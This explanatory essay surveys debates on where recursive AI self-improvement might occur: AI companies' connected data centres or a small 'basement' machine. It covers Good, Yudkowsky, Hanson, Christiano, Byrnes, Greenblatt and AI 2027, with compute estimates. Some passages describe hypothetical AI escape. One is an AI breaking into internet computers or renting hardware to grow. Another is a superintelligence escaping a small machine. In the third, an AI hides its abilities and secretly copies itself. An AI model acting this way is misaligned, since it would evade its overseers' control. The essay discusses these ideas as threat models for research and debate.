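# Where AI self-improvement would happen: connected server clusters or small isolated machines

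## The question and the ideas it rests on

AI companies already use their own AI systems to write code, run experiments and help build the next generation of AI. At some point AI systems may do all of this work without human direction, each generation designing a better one. This could happen in a data centre, a building full of computers with an internet connection and a company's staff around it, or on a small machine that only a handful of people know about. The location affects who could notice, who could step in and how many groups would be competing, so people who disagree about the location often disagree about the danger too.

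When AI systems improve AI systems and each improvement makes the next one easier, the process is usually called recursive self-improvement. It is "full" when it no longer needs a human at any step.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, described AI self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people and could design a machine better than itself, which could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to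 keep it under control".

Good also expected the machine to be extremely expensive. He thought it would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with a vast number of components working at the same time, by analogy with the brain. He considered the worry that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and answered that it could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. He expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines working closely together until such a machine existed. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

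Good made the argument in a few sentences, and the philosopher David Chalmers spelled out its steps in *The Singularity* (2010). In his version, AI will reach the human level, soon after that it will be more intelligent than any human, and soon after that it will be as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Good's reasoning supports the last step. Chalmers pointed out that the argument assumes intelligence can be compared between systems, which a critic might deny. He also added the proviso "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest, or somebody actively preventing it.

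Chalmers distinguished the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which computers get faster but the designs need not get any cleverer. Suppose that doubling the speed of computers takes two years of design work. If AI systems running on those computers do the work, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on until physical limits intervene. Either explosion could happen without the other. The difference matters for location because faster processors have to be manufactured, while a better algorithm can run on existing hardware. Writers now use the term "software intelligence explosion" for accelerating AI progress that comes from better algorithms alone, with the stock of chips held fixed.

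### What counts as self-improvement

Good's idea of self-improvement was broader than a lone program rewriting its own code, though that is one possibility. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a process that can involve a whole research system of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks step by step), people, automated tests and computers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which covers the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, likewise uses "self" in the purely structural sense that AI contributes to AI research, which produces better AI. The improvement may be in code, chip designs, training data, or how a group of agents divides its work.

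Some writers doubt that "self-improvement" has a clear meaning. Eryk Salvaggio, in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), asks what the "self" is, and compares a closed loop without fresh input to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. Part of the problem is that researchers use the word for quite different things. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) lists systems that revise an answer before giving it, systems that learn from their own text, agents that rewrite their own code, and systems that carry out AI research. A system that revises one answer but starts the next task unchanged has not improved itself in Good's sense.

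Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, offer a way to tell the cases apart. They use the name "improver" for whatever mechanism proposes changes, evaluates them, selects among them and applies them. In their notation

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

where X is the thing under improvement, k counts the versions, Φ is the feedback about how version k did, and I is the improver. An AI system can get better round after round while I stays the same. Imagine engineers who run one fixed training procedure every month on new data: the system improves, the procedure does not. Improvement becomes recursive when the improver is itself among the things that improve.

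Even then the process may fizzle out, because progress tends to get harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) states that the loop feeds itself when each improvement in AI's research ability raises research productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next step. If each improvement makes research 10 per cent more productive but the next one takes 20 per cent more work, the wait between improvements gets about 9 per cent longer each time. If the two percentages are swapped, the wait gets about 8 per cent shorter each time, so progress speeds up on its own. On this account the turning point depends on the whole research system, including computers and people, rather than on AI reaching a particular level of intelligence.

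### Takeoff

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate has taken place, defines the end point in its entry *AI Takeoff* as AI capable enough to control the fate of civilisation. A fast takeoff lasts weeks or months and a slow one lasts years. Writers draw these lines in different places, though, and LessWrong's "soft" takeoff can last decades.

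AI takeoffs could differ in how evenly they are spread as well as in how fast they are. In a local takeoff, one project pulls far ahead of the rest of the world. The alternative is a takeoff spread over many organisations, which could also be very fast. According to LessWrong, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over this on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and in a live debate in 2011. "Local" refers to one project's lead, not to geography. If one company used its ten data centres on three continents to leave everyone else behind, that would be a local takeoff.

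### Compute, training and experiments

Compute is computing power. People measure a machine's compute in operations per second, where an operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. They measure the compute for a whole job by counting the total number of operations.

Most current AI systems are built around a model, which is essentially a very long list of numbers and instructions for calculating with them. Training sets the numbers by having a computer process an enormous amount of text or other data, or attempt tasks and receive scores, and adjust the numbers a little each time to do better. Running the model means using the finished numbers to answer a question or carry out a task. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but a company may run many copies at once. Because the finished numbers are a computer file, a model can run far from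 where it was trained.

AI research also needs experiments. A researcher with an idea for a better training method will typically train one small model with the change and another without it, compare the two, and then try again at a larger scale. *Research acceleration* (2026), from ChatGPT maker OpenAI, describes the other work involved, which is writing tests of a model's performance, building software for trying ideas at scale, catching bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and adding the successful ideas to the main training run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up everything else. OpenAI adds that compute also limits progress and may matter more as the other obstacles shrink. An AI system improving AI would therefore need compute to run itself, to run its experiments, and to train a successor if its method involved training one from scratch.

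The standard unit for comparing AI hardware is the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that can perform about 10¹⁵ (a million billion) operations a second in a number format common in training. Analysts count other chips in "H100-equivalents", so a chip with twice the performance counts as two. Companies link many chips together because a large training run would take far too long on one. Suppose, for illustration, that a run requires 10²⁶ operations and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. One chip would need about 8,000 years, while 30,000 chips sharing the work perfectly would need a little over three months. Chips can share the work only if they exchange results constantly, so companies build server clusters, which are groups of computers joined by fast connections to work on one job.

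An air gap physically separates a computer or cluster from the internet and all other outside networks. Machines behind the gap can still exchange data with each other as fast as before. Staff carry data and software in and out on storage devices, and the electricity usually comes from the regular power grid.

### Three questions inside "where"

A connected server cluster and a small isolated machine differ in size and connection, and people often assume they also differ in who controls them. Size, connection and control are separate matters, and none determines the others.

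*How much hardware does the process use?* This is measured by the number of chips doing the work, wherever they are. A desktop computer that sends its calculations to ten thousand rented chips therefore counts as a large cluster. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good imagined machines that communicate so as to act as a single machine. He wrote that if the communication was tight enough, it would be a matter of definition whether there was one machine or several.

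*Is the hardware connected to the internet?* A connection lets an AI system read new research, rent more chips or send files elsewhere, and it could also let outsiders gain access to the system. This is true whether the system runs on one computer or a hundred thousand.

*Do humans or AI systems choose and run the work?* A company could own the building and pay for the chips and electricity while AI systems picked every experiment. Humans can also hand over only part of the control. OpenAI classifies its researchers' use of AI agents using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI. The scheme divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. An organisation might leave the last five to AI systems and keep the deciding. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore asks anyone who speaks of autonomous self-improvement to specify how much human involvement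 remains, and at which points.

With two answers to each question there are eight combinations, and one can describe a plausible case of every one.

| Hardware and connection | Humans choose and direct the work | AI systems choose and direct the work |
|---|---|---|
| Large cluster, connected | A company's researchers tell AI agents which ideas to test in its data centre | AI agents in the same data centre pick the experiments and train their successors |
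| Large cluster, air-gapped | Scientists at a government laboratory use AI on a sealed network | AI systems run the laboratory's research, and staff only maintain the machines |
| One desktop computer, connected | A hobbyist has an AI system tune a small model | An AI system reads papers online and rewrites its own learning method |
| One desktop computer, air-gapped | A researcher tries out a new algorithm on an unplugged machine | A program on the unplugged machine redesigns and retrains itself |

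The table shows only that the definitions allow each case. Evidence is needed to settle whether one desktop computer has enough compute for the cases in the right-hand column. No row guarantees secrecy either, since an electricity company would know about a large air-gapped cluster, while a connected desktop computer could easily go unnoticed among all the others.

### From faster research to self-directed improvement

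AI systems already speed up research under human direction. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI next aims to build, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that would also work under human supervision. This work is a form of internal deployment, the use of an AI system inside the company that made it.

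In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, describes a system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable. It distinguishes two possible futures. In one, AI does most of the development work while humans still set directions and judge results. In the other, AI systems build their successors and people mostly oversee and verify. Anthropic expects the pace in the second future to depend on the supply of compute and on how quickly the systems find more efficient methods.

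The dispute about location is over how and where AI that speeds up human-directed research would turn into AI that controls its own improvement. Much of it depends on a few cruxes, such as how much compute the process needs. A crux is a question where changing your answer would change your view on the larger matter. There are three main views.

Yudkowsky and, more recently, the researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), have held that a small team could build an AI that very quickly surpasses human ability. Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could be enough to train and run a human-level system.

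Another view, closer to OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans, is that self-improvement would develop from the automated research AI companies already do in their own data centres.

Hanson expects progress to come from many organisations at once, so that no single project gets far ahead of the rest.

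## The case for self-improvement on a small machine

Yudkowsky originally pictured AI self-improvement as needing very little hardware. In this scenario, a few programmers write an AI that can understand and rewrite its own code. Each rewrite makes it better at the next, and it soon becomes far more capable than anything else on Earth. In his posts for the 2008 debate with Hanson, he described this as taking weeks or hours. He called the event "AI go FOOM", and people still use "foom" for a very fast local takeoff.

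The picture got its lasting name at the 2011 debate at the trading firm Jane Street. Yudkowsky spoke there of "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he said he had taken from someone else (transcript in Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). In his scenario, a team much like the small AI projects of the day would find some deep new insights, combine them with published research, and work in private until they had an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (Hanson, 2011) reports that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards.

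### Why a few people might be enough

Yudkowsky thought AI researchers lacked understanding more than they lacked staff or computers. He guessed that they needed about ten more insights, each comparable to Judea Pearl's mathematical account of cause and effect. His evidence was that the brain's design has to be fairly short. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of data, at least 90 per cent of which he considered junk, and its roughly 30,000 genes have to build the rest of the body as well as the brain.

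Yudkowsky also compared humans with chimpanzees. The two lines separated about five million years ago, too recently for evolution to have built many new mechanisms, and their brains have almost the same areas. Yet chimpanzees do no science. Yudkowsky inferred that a modest change to a mind's design can make an enormous difference to what it can do. Hanson thought that minds owe their power mostly to their large store of knowledge, which a small isolated machine would have to rediscover.

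A short design can still take a very long time to find, so the genome is weak evidence about how soon a small team would succeed. Yudkowsky admitted that his figure of ten came more from intuition than from measurement.

The expected speed came partly from hardware. An ordinary laptop processor in 2011 ran at about two gigahertz, or two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires at most a couple of hundred times a second. If software could do the work of a brain a million times faster, it would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. According to the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Yudkowsky expected the decisive event to be the first working prototype, which "runs on a two gigahertz processor" and experiments on its own mental processes.

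The rest of the speed came from feedback. In his post *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky compared it to reinvesting the interest on a bond. Suppose a $100 bond pays 10 per cent a year. An owner who spends the interest collects $500 over fifty years, while one who reinvests it at the same rate ends up with about $11,700. In symbols, the return grows as

y = mt

when the owner spends the interest, where t is time and m is the rate. When the owner reinvests it, growth depends on the amount already there:

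dy/dt = my, so that y = eᵐᵗ for a starting amount of 1

An AI that improves itself can use each gain to make further gains, whereas human programmers improving an AI still have the same brains afterward. Yudkowsky argued that self-improvement should either peter out or become too fast for people to follow, because only a finely balanced law of diminishing returns would keep it at a pace in between.

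The equation doesn't establish that. One reader pointed out under the post that m can take any value. Compound growth of 2 per cent a year takes 35 years to double anything, which is neither a fizzle nor an explosion. Yudkowsky wrote that he did not believe this kind of mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff, and that he would stick to qualitative predictions.

### How small the machine was

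An AI that started on a small machine in a basement could later spread to more computers. *Hard Takeoff* describes an AI that runs on a thousand processors and improves itself so slowly that its planned changes will take another fifty years. It then breaks into poorly defended computers across the internet, or earns money and rents more machines. Yudkowsky compared this to adding uranium to a pile. The atoms behave just as before, but past a certain size each split atom sets off more than one other, and the reaction keeps growing.

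He guessed that 10,000 times as much computing power might make such an AI only ten times faster at improving itself. That would cut the fifty years to five, so most of the speedup needed to finish in weeks would still have to come from the feedback. The example also depends on an internet connection. Behind an air gap, the same AI would have only its thousand processors, and its plan would still take fifty years.

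Yudkowsky (2013) returned to the question of how much hardware is needed in a long technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, and his answer was larger than a desktop computer. He started from a crude estimate of all human thinking. Seven billion people, with 10¹¹ neurons each, 1,000 connections per neuron and 100 signals a second, come to nearly 10²⁶ operations a second. Matching that would take about 100 billion H100s. He then argued that very little of this thinking goes into research. Most people are not scientists, and scientists sleep, spend years at school and can share ideas only by talking and writing.

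One of Yudkowsky's examples was a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of people, who voted on their moves over the internet but could not pool what they knew. Yudkowsky later noted that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which weakens the example. After these deductions, Yudkowsky suspected that an AI could match humanity's research with computing power that "a moderately well-funded project could simply buy".

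He gave no figure for that budget. In the same report he described how a project only seven days ahead of its nearest rival could gain an unbeatable lead if its AI's abilities rose sharply near the end. He leaned towards this kind of local takeoff, though Hanson's arguments had persuaded him that a spread-out one was "not completely unthinkable".

By 2021 there was evidence against parts of this picture. AI had advanced through deep learning, the method behind today's models, in which training adjusts the numbers in a large network with many layers. In a written exchange with the investor Jaan Tallinn that September, Yudkowsky granted that deep learning had scaled up and generalised much faster and earlier than in the picture he had argued for with Hanson. He now distinguished two claims, neither of which requires a small machine. He was confident that an AI somewhat above the level of the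 mathematician John von Neumann, with access to its own source code, would reach superintelligence. He also thought that AI might gain a lot of ability before that point from more training and hardware alone, though he was unsure how fast.

### Byrnes and the human cortex

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that a small group will probably build superintelligence with little hardware and almost no warning, using a kind of AI that nobody has invented yet. Self-improvement is much less important to his scenario than to earlier arguments for a small machine.

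Byrnes starts from what today's AI cannot do. Most leading AI systems are language models, which learn mainly by predicting human-written text. When he wrote in 2025, no language model could build a company from scratch to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. Groups of people do this, so some method of learning makes it possible, and he doesn't think language models have it.

Byrnes thinks the method is in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. The human cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He sees it as more or less one learning algorithm, which starts out knowing nothing and learns vision, language, engineering and everything else from experience. The algorithm must be simple enough for the genome to specify. It must also be very general, because it evolved on the African savannah and people have used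 it to build rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of what the layers do, but Byrnes argues that none is complete, because a complete one would let somebody write a program that could do what people do.

If the brain works by computation, the cortex proves that such an algorithm exists, but not that it would be easy to find. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a more gradual takeoff, has objected that with so much money at stake, somebody would have found a much better method already. Byrnes concedes in response that profitable technologies rarely arrive in sudden leaps that could have happened years earlier, but he gives wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that still carried an unclaimed $1 million prize when he wrote. He argues that a problem can defeat everyone for a long time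 and still turn out to have an elegant solution.

### Training on a gaming card

Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card, the part of a home computer that draws the pictures in games, could train and run a human-level AI. He bases this guess on his views about which calculations the brain performs, and he defends it in separate work. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the compute companies were using for language models in 2022.

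He uses OpenAI's GPT-4 as the reference point for 2022. Training it took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². The table shows how long a run of that smaller size would take, assuming a gaming card performs 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴, and the chips share the work perfectly.

| Hardware | Time for 2 × 10²² operations |
|---|---|
| One gaming card | About 6 years |
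| Ten H100s | About 2 months |
| Forty H100s | About 2 weeks |
| 100,000 H100s | About 8 minutes |

Byrnes's own training times are shorter. He says one gaming card might take "many months", and that researchers would more likely use something like ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. Those times imply a run several times smaller than a thousandth of GPT-4's. The mismatch does little to weaken his argument, since a small company could rent forty H100s as easily as ten, but it does show how rough the numbers are. If training took a thousand times more compute, as much as GPT-4 needed, a two-week run would require about 40,000 H100s and could not be done in a basement.

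### From unimpressive to superintelligent

Byrnes expects the last stretch of work on the new kind of AI to be very short. If it took decades, others would notice and join in, and a small machine would matter less. He expects the new method to look like an obscure academic specialty until it first does something impressive that language models cannot, such as contributing to AI research. He guesses that getting from that point to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of work, which at the upper end is fifteen people working for two years. By his account, the same gap takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of AI progress through language models.

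The difference comes from how the two kinds of AI learn. A language model becomes useful early because it imitates human writing, but Byrnes thinks imitation stops helping once a model reaches roughly the level of existing human knowledge. An AI that learned as the brain does would have to work everything out for itself. He compares it to AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to make such programs as good as a skilled human, but little more to make them far better. By the time a brain-like AI could use language and do useful research, its makers would have solved nearly all the hard problems. They could then make it larger and faster, or run many copies that shared what they learned.

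Byrnes adds that if researchers did get stuck, they could turn to some 100,000 existing papers on the details of the brain. Those details would be easy to use once people understood the broad outline of how the brain learns.

Language models are an obvious counterexample. Their designers have spent years finding improvements that, by a common account, add up to an enormous gain in efficiency, and a brain-like AI might need the same long series of refinements. Byrnes responded to this objection in a note he added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, drawing on a later essay of his. He thinks the common account is somewhat misleading. To the extent that it is true, he attributes the gains to language models' heavy reliance on data and compute, which a brain-like AI would not share. This is a reason to doubt the comparison, but nobody has built a brain-like AI whose development could be measured.

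Byrnes expects it to take between zero and two years to get from the first impressive result to superintelligence. Zero is possible because a single training run might pass both points, perhaps in the same week. He is much less sure when this would begin. In 2025, his guess was "probably 5 to 25 years".

None of this requires the AI to improve itself. Byrnes explains why with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

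rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving

People who expect a fast takeoff from language models usually think that improving AI will get harder, but that the effort put into it, much of it by AI systems, will grow even faster. If the work becomes ten times harder and the effort grows a hundredfold, progress is ten times faster. Byrnes gets the same result without more effort, because he expects the new method to be far easier to improve. If the work is a tenth as hard, the same fifteen people make progress ten times faster.

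Byrnes also disagrees with Yudkowsky about how much self-improvement would matter. He thinks an AI good enough to do excellent AI research would already be good at nearly everything else, so self-improvement would only shorten the end of a takeoff that was mostly over. People could therefore direct the AI's development almost until superintelligence arrived. They might never put the AI to practical use before then, even inside their own organisation, because engineers' time would be better spent improving it. Like Yudkowsky, Byrnes imagines a small machine that is obscure but not isolated, and he mainly expects the superintelligence to escape from it onto the internet, in a world otherwise much like today's.

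### Would a large cluster get there first?

Many of Byrnes's critics expect language models to reach superintelligence before anyone makes a different method work. He answers that language models never will, no matter how much training or software is added. He doesn't argue for this in the essay, and he accepts that he could be wrong.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a different objection in the comments under *Foom & Doom 1*. It applies even if language models don't lead to superintelligence, and he put the chance that basically scaling them up would get there at only about 30 per cent. He argued that new technologies usually work badly before they work well. An early version of Byrnes's algorithm might need a thousand times more compute than the brain does, and only an organisation with a large cluster could run it. Greenblatt expects someone to automate big parts of AI research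 on such a cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

By Byrnes's numbers, if the finished algorithm needs 2 × 10²² operations, a version a thousand times less efficient needs 2 × 10²⁵, the number used to train GPT-4. AI companies can afford that much computing, but a basement team cannot. The outcome depends on how long the thousandfold gain takes. If efficiency doubled every six months, the gain would take about five years, and the companies would have the new AI for all of that time. If it took a few person-years of work, a small team might finish it before anyone else took an interest.

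Byrnes replied that a worse version would come first but would do nothing impressive. The parts of a brain-like AI might achieve little until nearly all of them were in place. Another commenter doubted this, because evolution must have built the brain in small steps that were each useful at the time. Someone else replied by comparing the brain to a steam engine. Engineers developed steam engines gradually from cruder working machines, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may find that it doesn't run until the last piece is in.

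The two also disagreed about imitation. Greenblatt thought developers would mix the new method with training on human text, or with language models themselves, and so get useful results earlier and more gradually. Byrnes expected this to hold the AI back, because an imitator learns to repeat a baffling remark instead of asking what it means, as a person would. Greenblatt replied that people do learn by imitation, and that an AI could make better use of it because it can read far more.

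AlphaZero did not settle the disagreement either. Greenblatt estimated that going from a skilled human's level at Go to far above the best human takes 30 to 300 times more compute. AI programs also took many years to pass through the range of human skill in chess and Go. Byrnes suggested that language models correspond to the older Go programs and his new method to the ones that overtook them. Greenblatt pointed out that in this comparison, unlike in the basement story, language models would already have automated a good deal of human work before the new method arrived.

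### The 3 per cent estimate

Greenblatt gave the basement scenario a probability of about 3 per cent. In this scenario, a small team with less hardware than 32 H100-equivalents builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger and better-equipped group creates powerful AI. The estimate assumes that other groups are not deliberately holding back for a long period, for example because of government rules. He called it a rough personal view and said he would raise it slightly to account for the views of people who think the scenario is more likely.

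Greenblatt's 3 per cent estimate covers only the fastest version of what Byrnes expects. On the assumptions in the table, 32 H100s could perform about 1.5 × 10²² operations in two weeks, or three-quarters of one training run. Greenblatt was therefore judging something close to the case in which a single run is enough. A small team that took eighteen months would fit Byrnes's forecast but would not count towards the 3 per cent. Greenblatt gave a higher probability, about 10 per cent, to a sudden jump worth at least two years of normal AI progress happening before AI can fully automate AI research.

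Greenblatt also thought that events so far counted against the basement scenario. People who expected gradual progress had predicted huge investment in AI, which then came, while the basement scenario gave no particular reason to expect it. He treated this as evidence favouring the gradual view by about two to one. Someone who started 90 per cent sure of the basement scenario should then come down to about 82 per cent, and someone who started at 50 per cent should come down to 33.

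### If language models become researchers

Byrnes expects language models to remain tools, which is partly why the small team in his scenario goes unnoticed. A common objection is that language models will discover the new algorithm themselves, as part of the AI research that companies are already automating. In *Foom & Doom 1* he answered that the models would help, but only as programming libraries and search engines do.

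The comparison to search engines no longer fits systems such as OpenAI's "research intern", which can handle some research tasks that last days. But Byrnes ruled out a more capable system, an autonomous researcher comparable to a human one. People still set the research priorities at OpenAI, and Anthropic has not reached full autonomy either. This evidence leaves open whether language models could invent a fundamentally different kind of AI.

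Byrnes's second answer was that he wasn't sure it mattered who finds the algorithm, because his concern is what happens afterward. Much of his argument still holds if language models find it. The cortex would still show that the algorithm exists, and his estimate of the training compute doesn't depend on who discovers it. The last stretch of research could even be shorter. A thousand AI researchers working at human speed would finish 30 person-years of work in 11 days, if the work divided perfectly and experiments ran fast enough.

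The claim that the discovery would happen in a basement is harder to defend. AI companies have the most capable language models and the chips to run many copies, so the discovery would probably happen in their data centres. They could also use it faster. A training run that occupies ten H100s for two months would take 100,000 of them just under nine minutes in the ideal case, and even a hundred times longer would be less than a day. An algorithm that needs little compute lets small teams take part, but they would lead only while the large companies didn't know about it or didn't take it seriously. Byrnes expects the companies to overlook it, but he also says that the researchers working towards it publish their results and code openly, where company staff and their AI systems can read them.

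Small machines would still matter if the method for training a superintelligence were discovered in a data centre. Byrnes thinks that once the method spread, tens of thousands of people and organisations around the world could train one from scratch, so he expects attempts at regulation to achieve little.

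## The case for self-improvement inside AI companies' data centres

Greenblatt's objection to the basement scenario, that an early, inefficient version would come first and need a large cluster, also supports the case for data centres. A few companies own the largest clusters, and they already use their models to help develop the next ones. As the models improve, managers have commercial reasons to give them more of the work. AI would then take over its own development in these companies' data centres, one task at a time and with their approval.

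### Why the largest clusters would get there first

In a debate with Yudkowsky about AI takeoff, Christiano suggested measuring AI progress by how fast the compute needed for a task falls, since computers usually need a lot of compute when they can first do a task, and less later (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

The head start that Greenblatt expected follows from this pattern, and it can be worked out for any gap in hardware. If the compute needed for some ability halves every h years, and one group has R times as much compute as another that uses the same methods, the larger group gets there earlier by

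h × log₂ R years

where log₂ R is the number of halvings that take R down to 1. A company with 100,000 H100s has about 3,100 times as much compute as a team with 32, the limit Greenblatt set for the basement scenario. That is between eleven and twelve halvings. If the requirement halves every year, the company is more than eleven years ahead. If it halves every month, the lead is just under a year.

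To win, a small team would need something like a single discovery that cut the number of chips needed by a factor of 3,000, which would eliminate the lead. In 2022, Christiano expected an important innovation to cut it by a factor of two or perhaps ten, rather than a hundred. After a tenfold cut, a task that used to need all 100,000 chips would need 10,000, still about 300 times as many as the small team would have.

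Few groups have that much hardware. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay that accepts self-improvement but not a fast takeoff, describes two or perhaps three labs as an emerging oligopoly, with the best models and the resources to build the next ones. Staff at these labs also already work with AI agents every day. It is an ordinary management decision to let an agent write the code for an experiment, run it overnight or suggest the next one. A company could make a long series of such decisions without ever deciding that AI should direct its own development.

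### Christiano's argument for a gradual handover

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano expected a slow takeoff, in which world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. World output currently takes about 25 years to double, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, so even his slow takeoff would be very fast by historical standards. His main reason for expecting it was that before anyone can build an incredibly capable AI, somebody can build a slightly worse one, which would already have enormous effects. Likewise, AI that is mediocre at improving itself should come before AI that is great at it.

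In the 2021 chat he applied this to the moment when AI takes over from human researchers, which he expected to come when AI could improve AI about as fast as they could. He asked why, if people need a year to double what AI can do, AI would overtake them only once it could do the same in ten seconds.

As a made-up example, suppose a company's human researchers produce one unit of progress a year. AI systems add an eighth of a unit in the first year, and their contribution doubles every year after that. Total progress in successive years is then 1.125, 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3 and 5 units. AI catches up with the humans in the fourth year, when research goes only a third faster than the year before. By then the company would have had several years to notice AI's growing contribution.

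Progress after the handover could still be quick. Christiano described a field whose speed doubles, doubles again six months later, and doubles again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, all the doublings after the first would fit into a year. Astral Codex Ten reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Christiano also made an exception for cases where people refused to use AI for AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then changed their minds. He thought a sudden takeoff very likely in those cases. In the made-up example, a company that waited until the sixth year would jump from one unit of progress a year to five, assuming that AI had improved just as much in the meantime. So the gradual handover depends on companies using their models as soon as they are useful.

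Christiano's argument was mainly about speed, but it also has implications for location. The mediocre self-improving AI would appear wherever people were spending the most on AI, which he expected to be large labs with compute budgets of at least hundreds of millions of dollars. He thought a newcomer could leap ahead only where others had spent little, as DeepMind's AlphaGo did in Go, where individual programmers had largely written the best earlier programs. He put spending on AI research in 2021 at roughly $10 billion a year and guessed that it would be in the trillions by the time AI was automating the research. He said that a jump from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year would bring him closer to Yudkowsky's view.

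### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky granted that weaker versions come first, but he saw no reason why they should come years earlier. For example, a nuclear reactor that almost sustained a chain reaction existed an hour before the first one that did, in Chicago.

Yudkowsky now put numbers on the uranium comparison from *Hard Takeoff*. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction dies out, and if it produces 1.001, the reaction grows. After 10,000 generations, a million neutrons would become about 45 in the first case and about 22 billion in the second. He argued that a tiny improvement to an AI could likewise turn self-improvement that dies out into self-improvement that runs away.

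Compound growth can still be slow, as with his bond. Neutrons go through thousands of generations in a few seconds or less, but if a generation of AI is a training run that takes a month, progress takes 58 years to double at a factor of 1.001. A fast takeoff therefore requires a factor well above 1 or much shorter generations. Christiano expected the process to become self-sustaining long before takeoff and to remain slow for a while.

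Yudkowsky also returned to the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano answered that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas AI companies are trying to make AI useful and would not overlook an easy improvement. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that forgot to set up a sales department. Its sales would jump once it hired one, but few companies that care about profit would make that mistake. Yudkowsky replied that small design changes with such large effects must still exist, whatever evolution was selecting for. That seems right but, like the genome, it gives little indication of how soon anyone will find one.

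He also doubted that the economy would give much warning, because regulation keeps new technology out of housing, medicine and much else. An AI could be powerful in the laboratory while world output hardly grew. This is a good objection to Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, but a weaker one to his account of the handover, since a company can use AI in its own research without the approvals that a new drug needs.

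In Yudkowsky's own illustration, DeepMind uses an AI on a dozen internal experiments, some of which help to build smaller AIs. Staff then apply the next version to itself, get excited by the result and give it ten times as much hardware. The resulting AI realises that it should hide its abilities and secretly builds a copy of itself elsewhere on the internet. Yudkowsky stressed that this was only one possibility, but it shows that by 2021 he and Christiano could both picture self-improvement happening in an AI company's data centre, even though they disagreed completely about its speed.

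The two also discussed Codex, an early coding model from OpenAI. Christiano predicted a series of bad and then slightly less bad coding assistants, which would make programming much faster well before AI could threaten the world. Yudkowsky said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two should surprise him much. AI companies now rely on coding assistants that improved in steps, much as Christiano predicted. This is some evidence for Christiano's view, but limited evidence against Yudkowsky's, which was compatible with almost any path.

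### *AI 2027* and a takeoff of months

A company could hand over its research to AI gradually and still have a superintelligence within a year. *AI 2027*, by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster Eli Lifland and colleagues (2025), describes such a scenario in detail. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds the biggest data centres in the world, stays three to nine months ahead of its competitors and concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research.

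| Date in the scenario | What AI does at OpenBrain | What people do | Speed of algorithmic progress compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Handles well-specified coding tasks | Run the research and manage the AI closely | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Carries out experiments almost as well as the best engineers | Each researcher manages a team of AI agents | 3 times |
| March 2027 | 200,000 copies write code better than any human | Choose directions and manage the teams | 4 times |
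| June 2027 | Works like a large corporation, with its own managers | Give high-level feedback, without which research would slow by half | 10 times |
| September 2027 | 300,000 copies do research better than any human | Can barely follow | About 50 times |

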